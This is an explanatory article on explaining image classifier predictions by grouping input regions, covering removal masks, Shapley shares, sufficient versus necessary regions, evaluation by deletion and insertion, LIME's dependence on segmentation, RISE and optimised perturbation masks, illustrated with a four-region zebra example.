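# Explaining a Classifier's Prediction by Dividing Its Input into Relevant Groups

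## Masks, saliency and the meanings of relevance

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "horse" or "giraffe". The class with the highest score is its prediction. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those parameters about why a particular photograph was classified as "zebra". In feature attribution, a branch of explainable AI, researchers try to explain one prediction at a time by marking the parts of the input that produced it. These parts, called features, can be pixels, image patches, words in a sentence or columns in a table.

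Marking the relevant parts of an input is useful in practice because a classifier can be right for a poor reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagined a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could reach perfect accuracy on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Marking the regions it relied on might reveal this, but measuring its accuracy on this dataset would not.

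The usual marked-up picture is a saliency map, which shows each pixel's attribution, a number representing its share in the prediction. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 attributions, and a single pixel rarely means anything by itself, so many methods work with groups, sets of features that the explanation treats as one unit. In an image, a group is a region. One common type is the superpixel, a patch of adjacent pixels of similar colour that a segmentation algorithm finds without using the classifier.

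### Scores, masks and baselines

Papers define the score slightly differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit, the raw number that a network computes for a class before it turns the numbers for all classes into probabilities. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses the probability itself. Unlike a probability, a logit can be negative, but the reasoning is otherwise the same.

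To find out what a region contributes, one can take it away and run the classifier again. But an ordinary classifier does not accept a picture with a hole in it, so taking away means painting over. Two things specify the operation. The mask M has a 1 for every feature that stays and a 0 for every feature that goes. The baseline R supplies what goes in the gaps: black, grey, a blurred copy of the picture, or content from a generative model. With X for the original picture, the edited one is

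X × M + R × (1 − M),

worked out pixel by pixel. The paint is never quite neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a patch of plain green may count as grass, and so raise the score of animals that often stand on grass.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) finds this same operation in 26 published methods. It defines each method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures (such as the score or the error), and how it summarises the results of many removals. The summary is needed because n groups allow 2ⁿ different masks, more than a person would want to read. The paper traces the logic of these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one removes a single circumstance and sees whether the outcome changes.

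### A classifier with four regions

With four groups one can read them all. Take a picture with a zebra's head (A), its body (B), some grass (C) and a fence (D), each covering a quarter of the image, and a classifier that computes

zebra score = 0.6 if A and B are both visible, + 0.3 if C is visible, − 0.1 if D is visible.

This example ignores the other classes' scores and treats the prediction as "zebra" when the zebra score is 0.55 or more, and as something else below that. The head and body raise the score only when both are present. The grass is context, like the snow behind the polar bear. The fence is evidence against "zebra", and real pictures also contain regions that lower a class's score. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) reports a washbasin photograph in which one subset of the pixels scored 0.757 for "washbasin",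 while the whole photograph scored 0.6.

| Visible regions | Zebra score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (full image) | 0.8 | zebra |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | zebra |
| A, B, D | 0.5 | something else |
| A, B | 0.6 | zebra |
| B, C, D or A, C, D | 0.2 | something else |
| C, D | 0.2 | something else |
| C | 0.3 | something else |
| none | 0 | something else |

Of the sixteen possible masks, only three give "zebra": the full image, the image without the fence, and head and body alone.

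### Taking a region away and changing it slightly

A perturbation explanation changes the input, usually by removing part of it, and records how the score changes. In the simplest form, given as a formula in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a feature's importance is the score of the original input minus the score with that feature altered. This gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the head and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the grass. The fence gets −0.1 because removing it raises the score.

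A gradient explanation computes, without altering the image, the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The calculation runs backwards through the network, so it requires access to the network's internals. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) divides attribution methods into two families by whether they need this access, since perturbation methods use only the inputs and outputs. Access to the internals makes gradient methods faster, because a few backward passes yield a heatmap of the entire picture, whereas perturbation requires one run of the classifier per mask.

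Gradient and perturbation methods differ more in practice than Covert and colleagues' description of gradients as infinitesimally small perturbations suggests. Darkening the zebra's head by one per cent leaves it visible and the score at 0.8, so the slope is zero for every pixel of the head. Painting the head over lowers the score by 0.6. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures local sensitivity and removal measures the effect of absence. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) concludes that finding out what a model relies on requires perturbing the input or searching through subsets of it.

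That seems right for the question of reliance, but removal has a weakness because it produces pictures unlike any photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of image on a plain background "balloon" with high probability, whatever the piece shows. A change in the score after a removal is therefore partly a response to the missing content and partly to the odd-looking picture.

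### Three meanings of "relevant"

Suppose someone reports that the grass was relevant to the zebra prediction. The claim can mean at least three things.

Calling the grass relevant can mean that it has a share in the score. Additive methods split up a fixed total, which Sarpong and Commey define as the score of the input minus the score of the baseline, here 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The single-removal numbers cannot serve as shares because they add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.4, which counts the joint contribution of the head and body, 0.6, twice. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging what a region adds over every possible order of uncovering the four regions. The head adds 0.6 if the body is already in view and nothing otherwise. Each case covers half of the orders, so the head's share is 0.3. The shares are 0.3 for the head, 0.3 for the body, 0.3 for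 the grass and −0.1 for the fence, which add up to 0.8.

The claim can also mean that the grass belongs to a sufficient group, one that keeps the prediction when everything else is removed. The head and body alone score 0.6, so they form a sufficient group without the grass, and no smaller group is sufficient. Or the claim can mean that the grass is necessary, meaning that removing it changes the prediction. The grass is necessary in this sense, because removing only the grass from the full image lowers the score to 0.5, below the threshold.

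| Region | Score lost when removed alone | Shapley share | In the smallest sufficient group | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0.6 | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| B (body) | 0.6 | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| C (grass) | 0.3 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| D (fence) | −0.1 | −0.1 | no | no |

The classifier can do without the grass in the sufficiency test but not in the necessity test, because the two tests start from different pictures. The sufficiency test starts from a blank picture and uncovers the head and body, so the fence stays covered along with the grass. The necessity test starts from the full picture and covers the grass, which leaves the fence in view. The fence lowers the score by 0.1, so the 0.6 from the head and body is no longer enough. The grass and the head have equal shares, so the shares don't show that the two behave differently.

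Real classifiers show the same difference. In 2017 Dabkowski and Gal used a photograph of several seals to compare the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification with the smallest region whose removal prevents one. The first was a small patch of one seal's face with whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90% confident. The second was far larger and covered the evidence for all the seals. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) explains this with an example of two dogs, where keeping either dog preserves the label "dog" but both must be removed to lose it.

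The choice between sufficient and necessary regions matters in medical imaging. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) applied both ideas to a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans it displays, the sufficient regions marked only one or two of the haemorrhages, while the necessary regions included at least part of every one. A doctor who assumed that the sufficient regions showed all the bleeding would miss haemorrhages that the network had responded to. The same experiment ran several popular attribution methods on 20 scans; many found sufficient regions, but none found necessary ones. This sample, from a single network, is too small to support a general conclusion about the methods, but it does show that a map can identify a sufficient region without identifying a necessary one.

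Both words also have stricter senses. The plain sufficiency test covers only the case where everything outside the group is painted over. Adding more of the original picture to a sufficient group can lower an image classifier's score or change its prediction. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a standard network, ResNet50, classified as "ladybug", as it did the full photograph. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (their paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another) changed the prediction to "adolescent newt". The zebra classifier's score also drops, from 0.6 for the head and body to 0.5 when the fence is added.

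The stricter sense therefore requires the prediction to hold whatever happens to the rest of the input. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) gives the example of a patient, Susan, whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. Her age of 55 or over and her blood type A are together a sufficient reason, because the classifier would reach the same decision whatever her weight. Among the four regions, head and body together fail this test because of the fence, but adding grass lets the group pass, with 0.9 when the fence is covered and 0.8 when it is not. The 2024 paper on brain scans has a related notion, "super-sufficiency", which requires every larger group to keep the model's output close to the original.

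The meaning of "necessary" varies in the same way. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, ask whether a feature must occur in every sufficient explanation. The grass fails this test if "sufficient" has its plain sense, since the head and body are sufficient without it, but passes if "sufficient" has the strict sense. The paper on brain scans requires that removing a necessary group bring the score close to the classifier's score when the whole input is hidden. The grass fails this test because the zebra score without it is 0.5, far from 0. None of these definitions is wrong. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points to a long philosophical tradition with logical, probabilistic and causal versions of necessity and sufficiency, and does not insist on any one of them. But saying that a region "was necessary"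 tells readers little unless the author says which test it passed. Below, "sufficient" and "necessary" have their plain senses unless qualified: a sufficient group keeps the prediction when everything else is removed, and a necessary group changes the prediction when it is removed.

Keeping the prediction is also a weaker requirement than keeping the score. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photograph, the classifier's confidence in the predicted class was 0.6 for the whole image but 0.04 for the sufficient region. The prediction stayed the same only because every other class scored even lower.

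### Checking an explanation

There is no ground truth against which to check an explanation, a point that *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) repeats from earlier work. Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that much of the disagreement comes from assumptions left unstated.

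One substitute for an answer key is a person's outline of the object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two regions share by the area they cover together, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. Dabkowski and Gal put a box around their salient region and counted it as correct if its IoU with a human-drawn box exceeded 0.5. If a person outlines the zebra, regions A and B, an explanation that marks the head and body gets an IoU of 1. One that also marks the grass gets only two thirds, even though the classifier does use the grass. Petsiuk and colleagues made this objection in 2018 with the example of a system that uses grass to detect cows. IoU measures whether an explanation agrees with people, not whether it is faithful. A faithful explanation matches what the classifier computes, whether or not it seems plausible.

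The deletion and insertion scores evaluate an attribution without human judgment. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the class score against the fraction removed. A good ordering makes the class score drop sharply early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In one example, covering about 4% of the pixels changed the classification. For the insertion score, one adds pixels to a baseline image in the same order, and a larger area is better.

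The four regions show how these two scores can disagree. With the points joined by straight lines, the order head, body, grass, fence has a deletion area of 0.175 and an insertion area of 0.475. Moving the grass ahead of the body changes the areas to 0.10 and 0.40. The second order does better on deletion because the body no longer helps the classifier once the head is gone, so removing the grass next lowers the output more. The first does better on insertion because the head and body raise the output only when both are present. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar trade-off on real images, where deletion favours sharply focused maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the early steps stay close to a real photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank. That is a fair argument, but both scores rely on painting over parts of the image,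 as do the perturbation methods they are meant to judge. If the paint misleads the classifier, the method and the test can both be wrong for the same reason.

There are therefore three questions to ask of any explanation by groups. The first is whether the groups came from a segmentation algorithm, a search or the classifier's own training. The second is whether the method measured a share, sufficiency, necessity or a slope, and against which baseline. The third is what finding would show the result to be wrong. An explanation of the zebra classifier is easy to check, because anyone can run all sixteen masks. A photograph with 50,176 pixels has 2 to the power of 50,176 masks, so any practical check covers only a tiny fraction of them.

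## LIME and image segments fixed in advance

To keep the number of possible masks manageable, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the picture into a few dozen regions, called segments, before it runs the classifier, and tries only a random sample of the ways to hide them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model that returns a score, such as a neural network or a random forest. Knab, Marton and colleagues survey its many variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) and name fidelity, stability and fit to particular domains as the method's main difficulties. For images, all three depend heavily on the segments.

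### How LIME works

LIME begins by dividing the image into segments. Its standard software uses Quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. Quickshift moves each point towards a denser part of this space, and the pixels that arrive at the same density peak form one segment, called a superpixel. The user cannot set the number of segments directly. SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), a common alternative, also produces superpixels from these five coordinates, but lets the user request a number of them. It spreads that many centres over the image in a regular grid, assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle.

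*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default settings. LIME draws 1,000 random masks, and in each mask every segment has an independent 50% chance of being hidden. It fills each hidden segment with that segment's average colour, whereas the 2016 paper used grey. The classifier then scores all the edited pictures.

Edited pictures that stay close to the original count for more. The 2016 paper gives an edited picture z the weight

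π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where x is the original picture, D is a distance between the two, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. This formula is the kernel, and it is the reason for the word "local" in the name.

LIME then fits a linear model g, which predicts the score from the mask alone. The model has an intercept and one coefficient per segment, and it adds up the coefficients of the visible segments. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise the loss

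L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's score for the edited picture, z′ is the mask that produced it, and the sum runs over all the edited pictures. To keep the explanation short, the 2016 version first selects a fixed number of segments and then fits coefficients for those only. The default software keeps every segment and adds a small penalty on large coefficients, a technique called ridge regression. Finally, LIME ranks the segments by coefficient and usually highlights the five with the largest positive ones.

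For text, LIME uses words instead of segments, so it needs no segmentation algorithm. The mask records which of the text's distinct words are present. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Among the important words for one post were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

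### The zebra classifier under LIME

With four regions there is no need to sample. If LIME uses all 16 masks and weights them equally, the best linear fit is

zebra score ≈ −0.15 + 0.3A + 0.3B + 0.3C − 0.1D,

where each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if not. For the full image this predicts 0.65, but the true score is 0.8. A linear model cannot express that the head and body count only together, so it spreads the error around. It is off by 0.15 on every one of the 16 masks, too low when the head and body are both visible or both hidden and too high when only one of them is visible. The fit accounts for 76% of the variance in the scores. Statisticians call this proportion R², and it is the usual measure of how well LIME's linear model matches the classifier.

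The four coefficients equal the Shapley shares only because this classifier never combines more than two regions at a time. If three regions had to be visible together for a score of 0.6, each would get a Shapley share of 0.2 and a LIME coefficient of 0.15. Kernel SHAP, which is closely related to LIME, weights the masks differently so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

The software's default kernel gives a picture a weight of 1 when no regions are hidden, 0.87 when one of the four is hidden, 0.50 when two are, 0.14 when three are, and almost zero when all four are. Refitting with these weights and no ridge penalty raises the coefficients of the head and body to about 0.41 each and the prediction for the full image to 0.73.

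Now suppose the segmentation algorithm puts the head and the grass into one segment. The classifier and photograph are the same as before, and all masks again have equal weight.

| Segments | Coefficients | Prediction for the full image (true score 0.8) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| A with C, B, D | 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| A with B, C, D | 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

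In the second row, the segmentation gives the segment with the head twice the coefficient of the body, although the classifier treats head and body identically. R² does not help detect this, since it is higher than with four separate segments. In the third row, the head and body form one segment, as they do in the classifier's formula, and the linear fit is exact.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known experiment with LIME tested whether people could use it to spot a bad classifier. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

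They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

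Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named the snow rose from 12 to 25. These are large changes, but there was no comparison group, so some of the effect may come from looking at the two mistakes a second time. The snow was also easy to segment because it covers a large area of fairly even colour, which almost any algorithm will separate from a dog.

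The same paper also reports a test without human participants. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so the correct words were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on text, where the groups are given, but it doesn't show how well LIME works when an algorithm has to create the groups.

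### What more masks can and cannot fix

Two runs of LIME on the same picture can give different coefficients because each run draws its own masks. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2020), in *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*, found that this gave identical settings different scores when they tried to optimise LIME explanations automatically. Using more masks reduced the variation but didn't remove it. Fixing the random seed, which determines the masks drawn, made the results repeatable, but another seed could still give a somewhat different answer. A fixed seed therefore hides the variation without reducing the error. The later discussion of stability certificates considers whether the gap between two segments is large enough to persist in another run.

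Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the variation does disappear in the limit. For a bounded score and a version of LIME without the ridge penalty, the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of masks grows. Up to constants, the number of masks that guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − η is

max(M, M²) × ε⁻² × d⁷ × exp(4/ν²) × log(8d/η),

where M bounds the score, d is the number of segments and ν is the width of the software's kernel. The factor d⁷ means that doubling the number of segments multiplies the guarantee by at least 128. At the default width of 0.25 the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so nobody could use the formula to choose a number of masks. In practice LIME does far better. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, 1,000 masks gave coefficients close to the predicted limit.

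The limit itself is more useful than the bound. When the kernel is wide, so that all masks count about equally, a segment's coefficient is

2 × (average score when the segment is visible − average score over all masks).

For the zebra's grass this is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.3, as before. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated the coefficients for a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape crosses p segments, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), even if it contains only a sliver of the shape.

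Garreau and Mardaoui call this an even division of importance and consider it reasonable. The segments are ranked correctly, but their total importance shrinks as their number grows. Two segments get 0.5 each, while five get 0.0625 each, or 0.31 altogether. A pattern that the classifier needs as a whole can thus fade from the explanation because the segmentation algorithm split it. Zebras are a likely case, since *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lists their stripes among the things that interfere with LIME's superpixels.

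The settings cause two more problems that extra masks do not fix. The first is that most masks hide too much of the image. Quickshift produced about 60 segments per image in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments. If a coin flip decides whether to hide each segment, a typical mask hides about 30 of them, and the chance of hiding six or fewer is roughly one in 20 billion. The "local" explanation is then based almost entirely on images with about half their content missing. The second problem is that the default paints each hidden segment with its own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui note that if the paint resembles what was there, a segment can get a coefficient near zero, however important it is. A patch of even snow, for example, would look almost the same after painting. The husky experiment used the 2016 method, which paints segments grey, and LIME might have missed the snow with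 the later default.

The same paper relates LIME to the gradient methods. Integrated gradients averages the slope of the score along a straight path from the baseline to the image, then multiplies it by the change in each pixel. For a linear classifier, LIME's coefficient for a segment equals the sum of these values over the segment. For neural networks, the match is less exact. The two methods' lists of the top five segments had an IoU of 0.99 on a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 on InceptionV3, a large image network, where chance would give about 0.05.

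### How much the segmentation matters

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on microscope images of blood cells infected with malaria. They used 85 images that a ResNet50 network had classified correctly, each showing a single sign of infection, and measured the IoU between LIME's top segment and a region marked by hand. The average IoU was 0.52 for Quickshift with its default settings, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed, which grows segments outward from chosen starting points.

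These numbers exaggerate the difference between the algorithms. Schallner and colleagues had tuned the other algorithms to maximise this same overlap but left Quickshift at its default settings. Once they tuned Quickshift too, it reached 0.89, so much of the gap came from the tuning. The study shows that the choice of segments can move the highlighted region a long way, but it doesn't show which choice is most faithful to the network, because the overlap measures agreement with people.

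In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024), Pihlgren and Främling recombined the parts of perturbation methods into more than 300 versions and tested them on 1,000 photographs and three older image networks. They measured faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. The choice of segmentation affected the results substantially, but the formula that turns the classifier's scores into attributions had little effect.

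Their results contain an exception for small samples. With 50 random masks, LIME's formula scored 6.8%, against 16.0% for the formula in RISE, which averages the scores of the pictures in which a segment is visible. With 400 masks, LIME scored 24.1% and RISE 22.9%, and with several thousand they scored 25.8% and 25.6%. The images had about 49 segments, so with 50 masks LIME was estimating roughly 50 numbers from 50 observations and had no extra observations to average out the noise.

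Scanned documents are a harder case, because superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour and a page is mostly black marks on white. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. They measured consistency by running LIME repeatedly with different masks and computing the rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the same ranking of segments in every run.

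| Segmentation | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes, rest of the page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 |
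| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

Telnoff and colleagues' results suggest that the stability they attribute to matching segments to the document's structure is at least partly due to the number of segments. The most consistent segmentation is the plain grid, which has only 16 cells and cuts through words and tables. Combining the text boxes with ever finer grids leaves the boxes intact, but consistency falls with each step, down to 0.615, well below SLIC. Telnoff and colleagues also plot consistency against the number of segments and find the same decline, and they acknowledge that fewer segments make the estimation easier.

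Using rank correlation as the measure may also account for some of the decline. It counts every segment, including dozens of blank ones in nearly random order, so it can be low even when the top few segments never change.

A fair test would hold the number of segments constant. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, did this for photographs by tuning five segmentation methods to produce about 21 segments per image. They ran LIME 16 times on each image, and the average standard deviation of a coefficient was between 0.010 and 0.012 for all five methods. Their measure and images were different, but the result suggests that most of the stability gain on documents would disappear if the methods produced equal numbers of segments, though meaningful segments may still help in other ways.

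The insertion scores on documents depend on what each segmentation allows LIME to hide, so the higher score for text boxes (0.764, against 0.374 for SLIC) is not clear evidence that they help. Turning the rest of the page into one extra segment cuts the text-box score from 0.764 to 0.179. This is probably because the test with text boxes alone never blackens the page around them, so its starting picture still looks like a document. The R² values are easier to interpret, and all are modest. With SLIC, the linear model accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the network's scores, so its coefficients are a poor guide to how the network behaves.

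The stronger argument for text boxes is that they help LIME reveal a shortcut in the data. Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code that reveals their class, and earlier studies had found that networks rely on these codes and lose accuracy when someone obscures them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and on 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important segment. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it.

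This is the same problem as with the head and the grass, and here it matters in practice, because someone who checked the network with SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut on those ten pages. The comparison favours the text boxes, since the 15 pages were chosen using them, and any pages on which the code was found only with SLIC would be left out. Covering only the code and running the network again would show whether the code was necessary on a given page.

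### Better segments

Choosing good segments usually requires outside knowledge, but Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues instead use a search algorithm to tune the segmentation. Their system searches for settings that give a high R² and a top segment with a large coefficient and a small area, then averages the best explanations it finds. The last two goals are questionable because they favour explanations with one small decisive spot, and a classifier may well be using evidence from all over the image.

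LIMEcraft lets the user draw or upload an outline around an object, then divides the inside and the outside into segments separately, so that no segment crosses the outline. Hryniewska and colleagues tested it in 2021 on ten images of handwritten digits with added noise. Strong noise changed LIMEcraft's explanations less than LIME's, and weak noise changed both about equally. Twenty people who tried both tools rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, particularly on where the segment boundaries lay.

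The user can also change the colour, shape or position of the outlined area and see how the prediction responds. This can reveal effects that hiding segments cannot. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no segment is responsible. When Hryniewska and colleagues changed the colour of a skin lesion, a classifier switched from 55% confidence in one diagnosis to 99.8% in another. That classifier was only 64.6% accurate, so the example is better evidence of what the tool can do than of how colour relates to diagnosis.

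The LIMEcraft paper acknowledges that people drawing segments by hand do not outline what they do not expect to matter, such as a lesion they have failed to notice. LIMEcraft still segments the rest of the image automatically, so snow behind a husky would probably show up anyway. But a document code could end up in the same segment as its surroundings, as it does with SLIC.

DSEG-LIME, a method by Knab and colleagues, segments the image with a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge and varied collection of images. The model, SAM (Segment Anything), tends to outline whole objects, such as a dog or a guitar. DSEG-LIME drops very small segments and assigns any leftover area to the nearest segment. It can also split the most important objects into parts and run LIME again. ShapBPT uses nested regions like these much more extensively.

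The evaluation used 100 ImageNet photographs and the EfficientNetB4 network, with up to three segments per explanation. Removing the explanation changed the prediction for 72 images with SAM's segments, compared with 33 to 44 for the four conventional algorithms. Keeping only the explanation preserved the prediction for 77 images with SAM, compared with 68 to 79 for the others. SAM's segments were therefore much more often necessary and about equally often sufficient. This may be because conventional algorithms can split an object into many pieces. If a dog is split into six and any three are enough to recognise it, removing three won't change the prediction. SAM's explanations were also somewhat larger, which makes both tests easier to pass.

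SAM's segments did not give better results in every test. When the test removed segments one at a time, plain LIME did worse with SAM's segments than with SLIC's (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), although all three LIME variants in the study did better with SAM's. SAM's advantage was also less clear for ResNet, which takes smaller images. Knab and colleagues warn that their method may do worse than conventional segmentation where finding the meaningful parts takes specialist knowledge. Segments shaped like everyday objects suit a classifier that relies on such objects, but nobody knows whether the classifier relies on them before explaining its prediction.

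## Extremal perturbations and the search for a decisive region

LIME can only highlight segments that exist before the classifier runs. Other methods drop the fixed segments and use the classifier's scores to find the decisive region. The earliest slid a square over the picture or hid random parts of it. Later ones treat the region as an unknown and solve for it.

### Sliding squares and random masks

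Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a network had located the object in a photograph or was relying on the object's surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The resulting occlusion map shows how far the score falls with the square at each position.

Hiding part of an image with a square requires choosing the square's size. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels on a "tiger cat" score and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A single square also can't hide two things in different places, so in a photograph of two dogs, hiding them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

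With the zebra classifier, the error is in the opposite direction. The single-removal drops add up to 1.4, above the full score of 0.8, because hiding the head and body together lowers the score by 0.6, the same as hiding either one. Only a test that hides regions in combination can reveal this.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018, hides random combinations of image regions. To make each mask, it draws a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is visible with probability one half, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. It then multiplies the image by the mask, which turns hidden areas black. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks and avoids the erratic scores caused by hiding scattered single pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network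 and 8,000 for another. A pixel's attribution is the average class score over the masks that leave it visible. Covert and colleagues note that this description ignores the soft edges, where pixels are only partly dimmed.

If every region of the zebra picture is visible half the time, RISE gives 0.40 to the head, the body and the grass, and 0.20 to the fence. The fence gets a positive number even though it lowers the score, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to the average score over all masks, which is 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from each number and doubling the result gives LIME's equal-weight coefficients again.

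On ResNet50, RISE beat LIME on both of Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, with a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.122 and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.694. But RISE used 8,000 masks to LIME's 1,000, which may explain much of its advantage, since Pihlgren and Främling found the two formulas almost equal at several thousand masks. RISE can still help find mistakes. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

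### Solving for the mask

Occlusion and RISE both produce a heatmap, which leaves the reader to decide where the important region ends. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) searched for the region directly, using two games. The deletion game looks for the smallest area whose removal makes the class score drop sharply, and the preservation game looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high by itself. These are close to searches for a small necessary region and a small sufficient region, except that they use the score instead of the prediction.

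The mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). The deletion game minimises

λ × Σ(1 − m) + f(x edited with m),

where f is the probability of the class, the sum measures the removed area, and λ is the price of each unit of area. The preservation game minimises λ × Σm − f(x edited with m). Because the mask values are continuous, a computer can work out how a slight change in each would affect the total, and can improve the whole mask in small steps. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps. They describe the method as model-agnostic, but these steps require the slope of the score, and so access to the network's internals.

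Minimising this formula directly gives bad masks. In one example, the optimised mask consisted of fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing the pole that the classifier was supposed to recognise. Both masks lowered the score by triggering quirks of the network that ordinary photographs almost never would.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step so that the mask could not depend on exact alignment. The full objective is

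λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × Σ|∇m|³ + average of f over the random shifts,

where ∇m is the change in the mask from one pixel to the next. For removal they preferred blur to a flat colour or random noise, because sharp contrasts create artefacts more easily.

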